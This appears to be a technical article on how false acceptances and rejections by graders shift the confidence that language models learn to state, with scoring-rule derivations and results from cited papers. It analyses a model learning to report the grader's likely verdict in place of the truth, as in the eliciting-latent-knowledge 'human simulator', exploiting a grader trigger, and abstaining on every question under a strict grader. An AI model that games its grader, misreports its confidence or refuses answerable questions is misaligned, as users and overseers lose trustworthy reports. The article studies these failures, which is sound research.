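# Grader errors in the correctness labels used to train language-model confidence

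## How language models are trained to state confidence

A language model's wrong answers read much like its right ones, so someone who cannot check an answer has to guess whether it is correct. One remedy is to have the model attach a number to each answer, such as "Confidence: 90%". This number, the stated confidence (q), is the probability the model reports that its answer is correct.

Without special training, a language model's stated confidence is often inaccurate. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 63 per cent of trivia questions correctly, and its stated confidence was off by about 35 percentage points on average. Training can correct much of this error, but it requires knowing which of thousands of answers were right. People are too slow to check them all, so a program usually does it. The grader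 is whatever decides, during training or testing, whether an answer counts as correct. Its decision on a single answer is the verdict, or correctness label.

### One question, from answer to reward

HotpotQA is a collection of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, each stored with a reference answer. One question asks which American composed the song "Glad to Be Unhappy", and its reference answer is "Richard Charles Rodgers". *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows the reply of a model that had no confidence training. The model gave a line of reasoning, then the answer "Randy Newman", then a confidence of 0.9.

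In training, a short program extracts the answer and the confidence from such a reply. The grader compares "Randy Newman" with the reference answer and rejects it because the two don't match. The verdict v is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. A reward formula combines v = 0 and the confidence q = 0.9 into a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that replies with higher scores become more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning. Under one common reward, derived below, the Randy Newman reply scores −0.81, while the same wrong name with a confidence of 0.1 would have scored −0.01.

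The grader in this example uses string matching, which compares the answer's text with the reference after some simple clean-up. The main alternative is a language-model judge, a second model prompted to decide whether the answer is correct. Both kinds make mistakes. If the reference is "Richard Charles Rodgers", a strict match rejects "Richard Rodgers", even though it names the right man. A looser rule scores word overlap using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. "Richard Rodgers" scores 0.8, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5, but the invented name "Richard Charles Newman" also passes, with 0.67.

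Two rates describe a grader's mistakes. The false rejection rate (r) is the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and the false acceptance rate (a) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If 60 of 100 answers are right and the grader rejects 6 of those 60, r is 6/60 = 0.10. If it also accepts 2 of the 40 wrong answers, a is 2/40 = 0.05. The two rates have different denominators, so neither alone gives the share of all verdicts that are mistaken, which here is 8 in 100.

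### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated confidences match how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 0.7 confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted into bins by stated confidence, commonly ten bins, and the ECE is the average absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and the share of its answers that are correct, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. For example, if a model gets three of five answers right at 0.9 confidence and two of five right at 0.5, the differences are 0.3 and 0.1. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.20.

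A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have 0.6 and 0.3, then five of the six right–wrong pairs are in the correct order, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and the model that always outputs 0.6 also scores 0.5.

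AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence in the last example leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but changes the ECE. Papers therefore tend to report both.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the true probability

A scoring rule scores a stated probability against the outcome. It is proper if no other probability scores better on average than the outcome's actual probability. A simple example is the Brier score, (q − v)², where q is the stated probability and v is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

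Let g be the acceptance probability, the chance that the grader accepts the answer. With probability g the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The expected penalty is

g(1 − q)² + (1 − g)q² = (q − g)² + g(1 − g).

The model's choice of q affects only the first term, which is zero when q = g. If g = 0.7, the average loss is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1.0. If the grader never errs, g equals the truth probability (p), the probability that the answer is correct. If the grader does err, g can differ from p, and the model still minimises its average loss by stating g, the probability that the grader marks the answer correct.

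Plausible rewards can fail to encourage a model to state the probability g that the grader will accept its answer. Suppose a model that states confidence q receives a reward of q if the grader accepts its answer and −q if the grader rejects it. Its expected reward is q(2g − 1), which is highest at q = 1 when g is above one half and at q = 0 when g is below one half. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model away from intermediate confidence values.

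### Supervised training on graded answers

In the oldest of the three approaches, a developer collects a model's answers, grades each one, and trains the model, or a separate classifier, to output the probability q that the answer is accepted. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that about a thousand graded answers were enough to beat methods that only prompt the model for its confidence. The usual training loss is −log q for an accepted answer and −log(1 − q) for a rejected one. This is the logarithmic score, which is also a proper scoring rule, so it has the same optimum.

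Training a separate classifier remains a competitive approach. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a second seven-billion-parameter model on correctness labels for the first model's answers. On HotpotQA, this classifier had an ECE of 0.07, against 0.03 for the paper's own reinforcement-learning method. On mathematics, the two tied at 0.10, but the classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The drawback is that every answer requires two large models.

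### Rewards with a calibration term

In reinforcement learning, the reward includes the verdict. For questions with known answers, the reward is usually v alone, which is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The model is not penalised for a wrong guess, and the reward does not depend on q. After such training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues measured 63 per cent accuracy, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC by stating 100 per cent confidence every time.

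Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score:

reward = v − (q − v)².

The reward uses the grader's verdict twice, to score the answer and as the target for the stated confidence. If an answer has probability g of passing the grader and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is g² − (q − g)². For any given answer, the best confidence is q = g, which gives an expected reward of g². Because g² increases with g, the model still does best to choose the answer most likely to pass.

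That second property requires the leading v. With the Brier term alone, the best attainable expected reward is −g(1 − g), which is zero for an answer that is certain to fail. A model could therefore earn the maximum reward by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that adding a reward for correctness to a proper scoring rule works if the rule is bounded and the reward is large enough. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Even with v added, an answer with an even chance of acceptance earns about −0.19 on average under that penalty, less than the zero for an answer that is certain to fail.

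Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs attached. Two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model saw different degrees of missing evidence. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, the new reward produced an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, at almost the same accuracy (62.1 per cent against 63.0). Across six other question sets, the average ECE was 0.21, better than the 0.46 of ordinary training but still far from calibrated. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its own uncertainty, without the new reward, only reduced its HotpotQA error to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

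*Rewarding Doubt* uses the logarithmic rule, which gives a stated confidence q a reward of log q if the grader accepts the answer and log(1 − q) if the grader rejects it. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily. At q = 0.9, the penalty is 2.3 for a rejected answer and 0.1 for an accepted one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip q slightly away from 0 and 1, where the logarithm could be infinite. To avoid encouraging deliberately bad answers, they generate the answer first, hold it fixed, and reward only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The grader's verdict therefore doesn't directly influence which answer the model gives.

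A proper rule can also do without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, start from the fact that a model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Where the confidence is due, they read off the probabilities w₀ to w₁₀₀ of the tokens 0 to 100 and compute a tokenized Brier score:

loss = Σ wᵢ (v − i/100)².

If the model puts probability 0.6 on "90" and 0.4 on "50" and the grader rejects the answer, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. If the grader accepts it, the loss is 0.106. The expected loss is linear in the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens, so it is lowest when all the probability is on one token. Because the penalty is quadratic, that token is the one nearest to g, the probability that the grader accepts the answer. The loss covers all 101 possible confidences at once, so training needs only one answer per question.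 With 2,000 questions and four minutes of training, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B. A proper scoring rule determines the optimum but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it, and for Qwen2.5-7B ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

### Rewards for abstention

The remaining approach lets the model abstain by replying "I don't know" instead of stating a numerical confidence, and the reward favors abstaining when an answer would probably be marked wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an incorrect answer. An answer that the grader accepts with probability g scores 2g − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining only if g is above one half. The grader's verdicts determine the reward for every answer, so they also determine which questions are above that threshold.

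The reward of 0 for abstaining matters because the training algorithm samples a group of replies to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a group contains two abstentions and two wrong answers, and everything short of a correct answer earns −1, all four rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With 0 for abstention, the average is −0.5, so the abstentions score above it and the wrong answers below. On four question sets without access to search, Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong answers to 53.1 per cent of questions before training and 20.5 per cent after, while its accuracy fell only from 32.1 to 31.0 per cent. Training with the two-valued reward instead raised accuracy to 36.7 per cent and wrong answers to 63.3 per cent, so the model no longer abstained at all.

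Wei and colleagues compare this with a supervised version of the same idea. For each training question they sample 256 answers, and if none is correct they replace the stored answer with "I don't know", so each training label depends on 256 verdicts. This version abstained more indiscriminately. Its wrong answers fell to 33.5 per cent, but its accuracy dropped to 19.9 per cent.

### A recent result and the graders behind the numbers

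Guo and colleagues report one of the larger improvements from training with a calibration reward. For Llama-3-8B on factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The body of their paper describes the linear reward of plus or minus q, which would have pushed every confidence to 0 or 1. The appendix gives the final reward as 2qv − q², which is algebraically identical to the RLCR reward and is consistent with the trained model's many intermediate confidences.

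The reported starting ECE of 0.383 is probably too low, which would make the improvement larger. Before training, average confidence was 0.869 and accuracy was 0.345, and an ECE computed in the usual way cannot be smaller than the gap between them, 0.52. The final figure is less certain. In a breakdown over 2,500 questions from five sets, the trained model's ECE was 0.119 overall but 0.211 on the trivia set TriviaQA, barely better than the 0.242 before training. The trained model answered 68 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly with an average confidence of about 0.48, so training had turned overconfidence into underconfidence on that set.

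These numbers most likely come from string matching. For a companion experiment, in which the model marks doubtful steps in its reasoning, Guo and colleagues specify a grader that accepts an exact match or an F1 above 0.5. They do not name a different grader for the confidence experiment.

Damani and colleagues, unusually, report that grader errors on mathematics could destabilise training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. The table lists the graders used in the four papers that train numerical confidence.

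| Paper | Grader in training | Grader in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Exact string match (HotpotQA); math-verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions | The same two, plus a Llama-3.1-8B judge that sees the reference answer, for trivia and multiple choice |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | F1 above 0.5 against the best-matching reference answer | The same; exact string match for multiple choice |
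| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o as judge (HotpotQA); access to the reference answer not specified | GPT-4o for HotpotQA and TruthfulQA; comparison of the extracted answer with the reference elsewhere |
| Guo and colleagues | Probably exact match or F1 above 0.5 | Probably the same |

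## What a confidence reward teaches when the grader makes mistakes

Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by stating g, the probability that the grader accepts its answer. Someone reading the confidence wants p, the probability that the answer is correct. The difference between g and p depends on how often the grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

### From truth probability to acceptance probability

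A grader can accept an answer in two ways. Either the answer is right and the grader doesn't wrongly reject it, which has probability p(1 − r), or the answer is wrong and the grader lets it through, which has probability (1 − p)a. The acceptance probability is the sum:

g = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − r)p.

This is a straight line with intercept a and slope 1 − a − r. For a perfect grader, both error rates are zero and g = p. For any other grader, the best confidence is still g, which equals p only where the line crosses g = p. The guarantee that Damani and colleagues prove for their reward has the same limit. When answers are graded by exact string match, as in their HotpotQA runs, the guarantee is only for calibration to the string match.

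The formula comes from the theory of learning from noisy labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, studied what a classifier learns when some training labels are wrong. In the relevant case, a random process flips positive labels with one fixed probability and negative labels with another. A classifier that fits these labels with a proper loss learns the probability that a label is positive after the flipping. When right answers are the positive examples, the line above gives this probability.

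Two invented graders illustrate the size of the effect. The strict one accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 35 per cent of right ones (a = 0.05, r = 0.35), as a string match against too few reference answers might. The lenient one accepts 40 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 5 per cent of right ones (a = 0.40, r = 0.05), as a language-model judge that accepts answers too readily might.

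| Truth probability p | Best confidence, strict grader (0.05 + 0.60p) | Best confidence, lenient grader (0.40 + 0.55p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.455 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.675 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

False rejections only affect right answers, so they distort confidence most when p is high. With the strict grader, an answer that is 95 per cent likely to be right gets a confidence of 0.62, while one that is 10 per cent likely to be right gets 0.11, which is close to correct. False acceptances only affect wrong answers, so the lenient grader barely changes the confidence of answers that are likely to be right. But it raises the confidence of a 10 per cent answer to 0.455, and an answer that is certain to be wrong gets 0.40.

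Suppose half of a model's answers have p = 0.95 and the other half have p = 0.10. A model trained to the optimum with the strict grader has an ECE of 0.17 against the truth, and one trained to the optimum with the lenient grader has an ECE of 0.19. Both have an ECE of zero against the verdicts of the grader they were trained with.

Equal error rates still move each confidence towards 0.5. With a = r = 0.10, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and a confidence of 0.05 becomes 0.14. If half of the answers are right, the average confidence is still correct.

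### Where the model stops answering

A reward for abstention turns the same shift into a change of behaviour. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.5. This is the TruthRL reward on a different scale, so the model should again answer only when g is above 0.5. In terms of the truth probability, it should answer when

p > (0.5 − a)/(1 − a − r).

For a perfect grader, the threshold is p = 0.5. For the strict grader, it is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the model withholds answers that have less than a 75% chance of being correct. For the lenient grader, it is 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, so the model answers even when it has only a 20% chance of being correct.

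If the questions are spread evenly over all values of p, a model trained with a perfect grader answers half of them and gets 12.5 per cent of all questions wrong. With the strict grader, it answers a quarter and gets 3 per cent of all questions wrong. With the lenient grader, it answers 82 per cent and gets 33 per cent of all questions wrong. Someone comparing these models might conclude that one is cautious and another reckless, although all three have the same knowledge.

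The strict grader becomes a more serious problem if the developer wants a careful model and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at twice the reward for a right one. The model should then answer only when g exceeds two thirds. Under the strict grader, g never exceeds 0.65, so the best policy is to abstain on every question, including those the model is certain about.

If the two error rates are equal (a = r), the formula leaves a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that this holds even when the error rate varies from one example to the next, as long as it is the same for both labels and below one half. They also show that it holds only for a threshold of 0.5. For example, with a = r = 0.10, a model that should answer above p = 0.80 will answer only above p = 0.875.

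### When the ranking survives

As long as a + r is below 1, the slope of the line is positive, and an answer with a higher p also has a higher g. Constant error rates therefore leave the order of the answers intact, and the AUROC measured against the truth doesn't change. (If a + r equals 1, the verdict carries no information about the answer, and above 1 the order reverses.)

Menon and colleagues tested this in the 2015 paper by flipping 20 per cent of the positive training labels and 40 per cent of the negative ones, then scoring a small neural network on clean test labels. The shortfall from a perfect AUROC rose only from 0.92 to 1.17 percentage points for handwritten digits, and from 2.49 to 4.91 for spam e-mails. The ranking stayed mostly intact despite severe noise, but noisy labels carry less information, so a model needs more of them to learn the same order.

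An AUROC computed from the grader's verdicts does change, because mislabelled answers count as ranking mistakes. The same paper gives the conversion. If α is the share of accepted answers that are wrong and β is the share of rejected answers that are right, then

AUROC on verdicts = (1 − α − β) × AUROC on truth + (α + β)/2.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. The strict grader accepts 41 answers, 2 of them wrong, and rejects 59, 21 of them right. Computing AUROC from the grader's labels then gives 0.68 instead of the true 0.80.

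This assumes that the error rates are the same for every answer, which is unlikely with a real grader. A string match, for example, will probably grade a one-word name more accurately than a phrase that can be worded in several ways. In the 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues prove that the straight-line formula still holds for each example with that example's own error rates. Suppose that a = r = 0.05 for names, while a = 0.05 and r = 0.60 for phrases. A name with p = 0.90 gets a confidence of 0.86. A phrase with p = 0.95 gets 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.95, or 0.38. The phrase is more likely to be right, but its confidence is less than half as high, and it ranks below every name that is more than 37 per cent likely to be right.

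Some phrases and names are still ranked correctly against each other. A phrase with p = 0.90 has a confidence of 0.37, well above the 0.14 of a name with p = 0.10. The order is also correct among phrases alone and among names alone. It is wrong only between a phrase and a name, when the difference in error rates outweighs the difference in p. A user who checks only the lowest-confidence answers would spend much of that effort on correct phrases.

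The 2016 paper also gives conditions under which the order is preserved even when error rates vary across examples. The error rates must depend only on a score that ranks the examples in the same order as p. Errors must be most frequent for uncertain examples and become rarer as examples get more certain in either direction, and r − a must not grow as p rises. These conditions fit a human annotator who errs mainly on hard cases. They fit a string match poorly, because its false rejections depend on wording, and it can reject an answer the model is almost certain of if that answer has several acceptable spellings.

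### Why constant errors do less harm to accuracy training

Constant grader errors have much less effect when the reward is for accuracy alone than when it also depends on confidence. Many developers have trained models successfully with imperfect graders, but mostly with accuracy-only rewards, so their success is weak evidence that moderate error rates are harmless when training confidence.

With an accuracy reward, the strict grader gives a right answer 0.65 on average and a wrong answer 0.05. If half the replies in a group are right, the group average is 0.35, so right answers score 0.30 above it and wrong answers 0.30 below. With a perfect grader, these differences would be 0.50. Subtracting the average cancels the constant a and leaves the correct signal multiplied by 1 − a − r, here 0.60. Training still shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones, but more slowly.

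*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in reinforcement learning, finds this factor in several independent analyses. The factor is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the group average. Many algorithms also divide by the spread of the rewards in the group, which adds another factor. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that shifting or rescaling the verdicts before this division has no effect on accuracy training, because the algorithm removes the change.

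In some of the survey's experiments, models learned well despite many wrong verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after training with reversed verdicts on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.85 per cent after training with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with reversed verdicts on 30 per cent of the questions, although in theory they should only have slowed learning. In another experiment, reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

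Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or if the reward includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With a KL penalty, multiplying the useful part of the reward by 0.60 has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the penalty by 1.67.

A confidence reward is different because the model has to learn the confidence level itself. Take two replies that give the same answer, with p = 0.95, under the strict grader. Under the RLCR reward, the reply that states 0.62 gets 0.384 on average and the reply that states 0.95 gets 0.276. Subtracting the group average lowers both rewards equally, so the difference of 0.109 remains. Longer training can therefore make up for a weaker accuracy signal, but it brings the stated confidence closer to 0.62.

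Rewards for abstention count as confidence rewards here, even though the model never states a numerical confidence. Abstaining earns a fixed reward regardless of the grader, so the decision to answer depends on the absolute level of g.

### Predicting the verdict instead of the truth

The difference of 0.109 is the general expected loss, (g − p)², calculated for this example. This loss consistently favors reporting how the grader will rule, so a model that knows the truth and reports it receives less reward than one that predicts the grader's ruling. The logarithmic score makes the incentive stronger. For the same answer, stating 0.95 instead of 0.62 lowers the score by about 0.51 on average.

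*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes a related argument about getting AI systems to report what they know. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what will happen in the vault and what the cameras will show. Another, the reporter, learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People who watch the video supply the training answers.

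At least two reporters would do well in training. The direct translator reports the predictor's information about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If someone replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the real diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

If people label every training example correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, so which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's tendencies. If people make a mistake that the human simulator can predict, the simulator copies it and gets a lower loss than the other reporter. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in principle, the training data must contain no systematic errors.

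Stating p corresponds to the direct translator and stating g to the human simulator, with the grader replacing the human. The argument is stronger for confidence than for the vault in two respects.

Even random labelling errors can distort the confidence a reporter learns to state. If people mislabel a random 10 per cent of the vault examples, a reporter that must answer yes or no still does best by telling the truth, because most labels are correct. But if it must state a probability, it does best by saying 0.9 where it would otherwise say 1.0.

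Second, predicting the verdict takes little extra knowledge. A human simulator needs a model of how people interpret a video, but a model that already estimates p well can get g by learning a few patterns in the grader's behavior, such as how often it rejects long answers. If the grader's error rates are constant, the model only has to learn a linear function from p to g.

Christiano and colleagues argue that if a training method favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect, it will still do so when a small number of labels are wrong. For instance, if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should be harmless. They also propose finding the few mislabelled examples that have an unusual influence on the reporter, then relabelling or discarding them.

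Neither defence suits an ordinary grader well. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that produced 10.4 per cent false negatives on mathematics problems, about a thousand times the rate in the 10,000-example illustration. Mistakes that common are a regular part of the data, so a search for outliers would probably miss them.

### What the argument assumes

The calculation identifies the optimum, but a trained model can reach it only if the grader's errors are somewhat predictable, the model can learn their pattern, and training lasts long enough.

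#### Predictability

Grader errors can shift the level of a model's stated confidence even if nothing in the question or the answer indicates when the grader will err, because the model can still learn how often it errs. If the names and phrases in the earlier example are equally common and all have p = 0.90, a model that can tell them apart states 0.86 for names and 0.37 for phrases. A model that can't states the average, 0.61, for both. Unpredictable errors don't distort the ranking, because the model can't tell which answers they affect, but they still move its stated confidence away from 0.90.

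Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the experimenters made the grader accept wrong answers half the time if they contained a certain trigger. Under accuracy training, the model did not learn to exploit this, because the trigger gave it too small an advantage. A confidence reward could teach the model the grader's error without such an advantage, because whenever the model gave an answer that contained the trigger and was certainly wrong, the confidence that earned the most reward on average would be 0.5 instead of 0.

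The model can't predict some grader errors. If a reference list happens to omit one of a person's aliases, the model can't tell from the question, and it doesn't see the list. Unless the model memorises that question during training, the error only contributes to the average error rate.

#### Ability to learn the pattern

The model has to keep its confidence between a and 1 − r, which a simple classifier may be unable to do. Menon and colleagues warn in the 2015 paper that a linear logistic regression can produce estimates arbitrarily close to 1 whatever the error rates are, so they used a small neural network whose output range could shrink. A language model that chooses its confidence from a list of numbers doesn't have this problem, because it can stop using the high ones.

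A model that has the capacity to learn the grader's mistakes may not learn them in training. A model that stays as far from the optimum as Qwen2.5-7B did under ConfTuner has not learned the grader's acceptance rate, let alone the finer pattern of its mistakes. A later section covers the evidence on whether language models learn such patterns and apply them to new questions.

#### Length of training

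A single verdict is weak evidence about which confidence scores best on average. When p = 0.95, the strict grader accepts 62 per cent of answers, and a confidence of 0.95 scores better than 0.62 on each accepted answer. A confidence of 0.62 still scores better on average, because 0.95 loses much more on the 38 per cent that the grader rejects. It takes about 35 verdicts on similar answers for this average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

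Even rare patterns would reach that small number. Suppose phrases with p = 0.95 and r = 0.60 make up only 2 per cent of the answers. By the same calculation, about 12 verdicts on them are enough, and 600 graded answers would provide those. A training set of 20,000 questions, the size Damani and colleagues used for HotpotQA, would provide 400 such verdicts.

These figures describe how much evidence the verdicts contain, but gradient descent may need far more. A rare pattern also has little effect on the model overall. Correcting the confidence of those phrases would improve the average Brier score by about 0.006, whereas a model that is right 63 per cent of the time and always states 1.0 would gain 0.137 by stating 0.63. Training probably makes the large correction first and corrects the rare patterns late, if at all.

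A KL penalty can hold the confidence near its starting value only if its weight is large. For the answer with p = 0.95, the optimum under a penalty of weight β multiplies the model's original odds of stating 0.62 rather than 0.95 by exp(0.109/β), which is about 3 when β = 0.1 and more than 50,000 when β = 0.01. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty.

Stopping training early does not reliably fix this, because language models usually start out overconfident. Suppose a model first states a confidence of 0.9 for an answer with p = 0.75. Training with the strict grader lowers the confidence towards 0.50, passing the correct value on the way. With the lenient grader, the confidence for an answer with p = 0.50 falls from 0.9 towards 0.675 and never reaches 0.50. Even with the strict grader, the average reward keeps rising as the confidence falls below 0.75, so the training curve doesn't show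 when to stop.

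## Errors of string matching and reference answers

String matching seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a right one because of its wording or format. The model produces that wording, so many of these rejections are predictable, and a confidence reward can train the model to report lower confidence when a rejection is likely. The reference answer can also be wrong, in which case even a perfect comparison produces a wrong label.

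### Extraction, clean-up and comparison

In string matching, a program extracts the final answer from the reply, cleans up that answer and the reference answer with the same rules, and compares the two. Any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

The grading program extracts the answer by finding a marker. In mathematics, this is usually a box that the prompt tells the model to put around its final answer. The checker that Cai and colleagues use reads only the last box, so if a reply boxes the two roots of an equation separately, the checker misses the first. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

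Clean-up is meant to remove differences that don't affect the meaning. For English trivia questions, the usual rules convert text to lower case and drop punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Rules like these can't match "Samuel Clemens" with "Mark Twain". A developer can list both names as reference answers, but matching then depends on how complete the list is.

A grader that compares an answer with a reference can require identical text, enough shared words or, in mathematics, equal values. Word overlap penalises fuller answers. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", one of the five words left after removing "The" matches, so the F1 score is 0.33. If the score must exceed 0.5 and the reference is one word, a matching answer can contain only one extra word.

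Mathematical answers vary in more ways. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 31 types of answers that a rule-based checker had wrongly rejected. The table shows some of their examples, and the last row shows one from Cai and colleagues.

| Reference answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Missing unit |
| 6 1/64 | 6.015625 | Mixed number against decimal |
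| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval against inequality |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 | Fuller answer |
| 1, 3 | 1 and 3 | Natural language |
| Any odd number of participants | odd | Shorter wording |
| 448/15625 | 0.028672 | Fraction against decimal |

Some of Xu and colleagues' other examples are debatable. They list 85.71 as a correct answer when the reference is 600/7, and 1.3% when it is 1.27%. Whether these rounded values are correct depends on the precision the question asks for. Any measured rate of false rejection therefore depends partly on how strictly the researchers define a correct answer.

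### Wrong answers that pass

Looser rules prevent some false rejections but also accept some wrong answers. For example, one rule accepts any answer that contains the reference string, so it accepts "15" when the reference is "5" and "Savannah, not Atlanta" when the reference is "Atlanta". It also accepts a list of guesses if one of them is right.

Word overlap can pass an answer with one wrong word, such as "4 July 1826" for "4 July 1776". Cleaning up the text before comparing it can cause similar errors. Dropping the article "a" shortens "vitamin A" to "vitamin", so "vitamin C" passes with an F1 of 0.67. Dropping punctuation turns "-5" into "5", so it matches an answer with the wrong sign.

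Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01 per cent. The checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. This threshold isn't visible in the overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers, which was 16.0 per cent. A model trained with a confidence reward based on this checker would do best to state high confidence in off-by-one answers only on problems with large answers, such as counting problems. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would lower the threshold to 1,000, and the checker would then accept 1988 when the reference is 1987.

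Strict checkers rarely accept wrong answers. In results that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99 per cent of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right.

### Measured rates of false rejection

Xu and colleagues measured false rejections on Big-Math, a collection of about 250,000 problems with reference answers. They sampled four answers per problem from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models then regraded each of these answers against the reference answer. A rejection counted as an error only if both models accepted the answer.

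By this standard, 87,000 (38.5 per cent) of the rejected answers were right. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found only one wrong. They did not check the answers that one or both models had rejected, so the number of false rejections may be higher. The most common cause of false rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting, then notation.

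The 38.5 per cent is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses and Xin cites it as a false-negative rate. The false rejection rate r is the share of right answers that were rejected. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make a million, so the checker accepted at most about 774,000. If all of those were right, r would be 87,000/(87,000 + 774,000), or about 0.10. It would be higher if some of the accepted answers were wrong or if many replies had no box.

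Xu and colleagues also regraded the answers that Qwen2.5-7B produced during accuracy training on 5,000 difficult problems. About 20 per cent of all sampled answers were false rejections, compared with about 9 per cent in the Big-Math analysis. The gap may reflect the choice of problems as well as the different models. Xu and colleagues chose problems that the reasoning model had passed only one time in four, presumably according to the same checker. A problem can have a low pass rate because its reference answer is hard to match, so a developer who selects difficult training questions by pass rate may be selecting for grader errors.

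Early in this training, the checker rejected all eight replies to about 50 per cent of the problems, while the two language models found no right reply for only 35 per cent. The model learns nothing from a group of rejected replies in accuracy training, but it does learn from one under a confidence reward. When every verdict is 0, the RLCR reward is −q², where q is the stated confidence, so the replies with the lowest confidence score above the group's average. On the roughly 15 per cent of problems where the checker rejected every reply but the language models found a right one, the model would learn to state a confidence near zero even when its answer was right.

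For r itself, the survey by Gupta and Joshi cites measurements of recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, which equals 1 − r. On mathematics, the average recall of rule-based checkers was between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions it fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. False acceptances are so rare here that a is close to zero, and the formula for the acceptance probability reduces to

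g = (1 − r)p.

The best confidence for an answer that is certain to be right is therefore about 0.9 in mathematics and about 0.5 in general science. If a developer trains on both subjects together, a science answer with p = 0.95 gets a confidence of about 0.48 and ranks below a mathematics answer with p = 0.60, which gets about 0.54.

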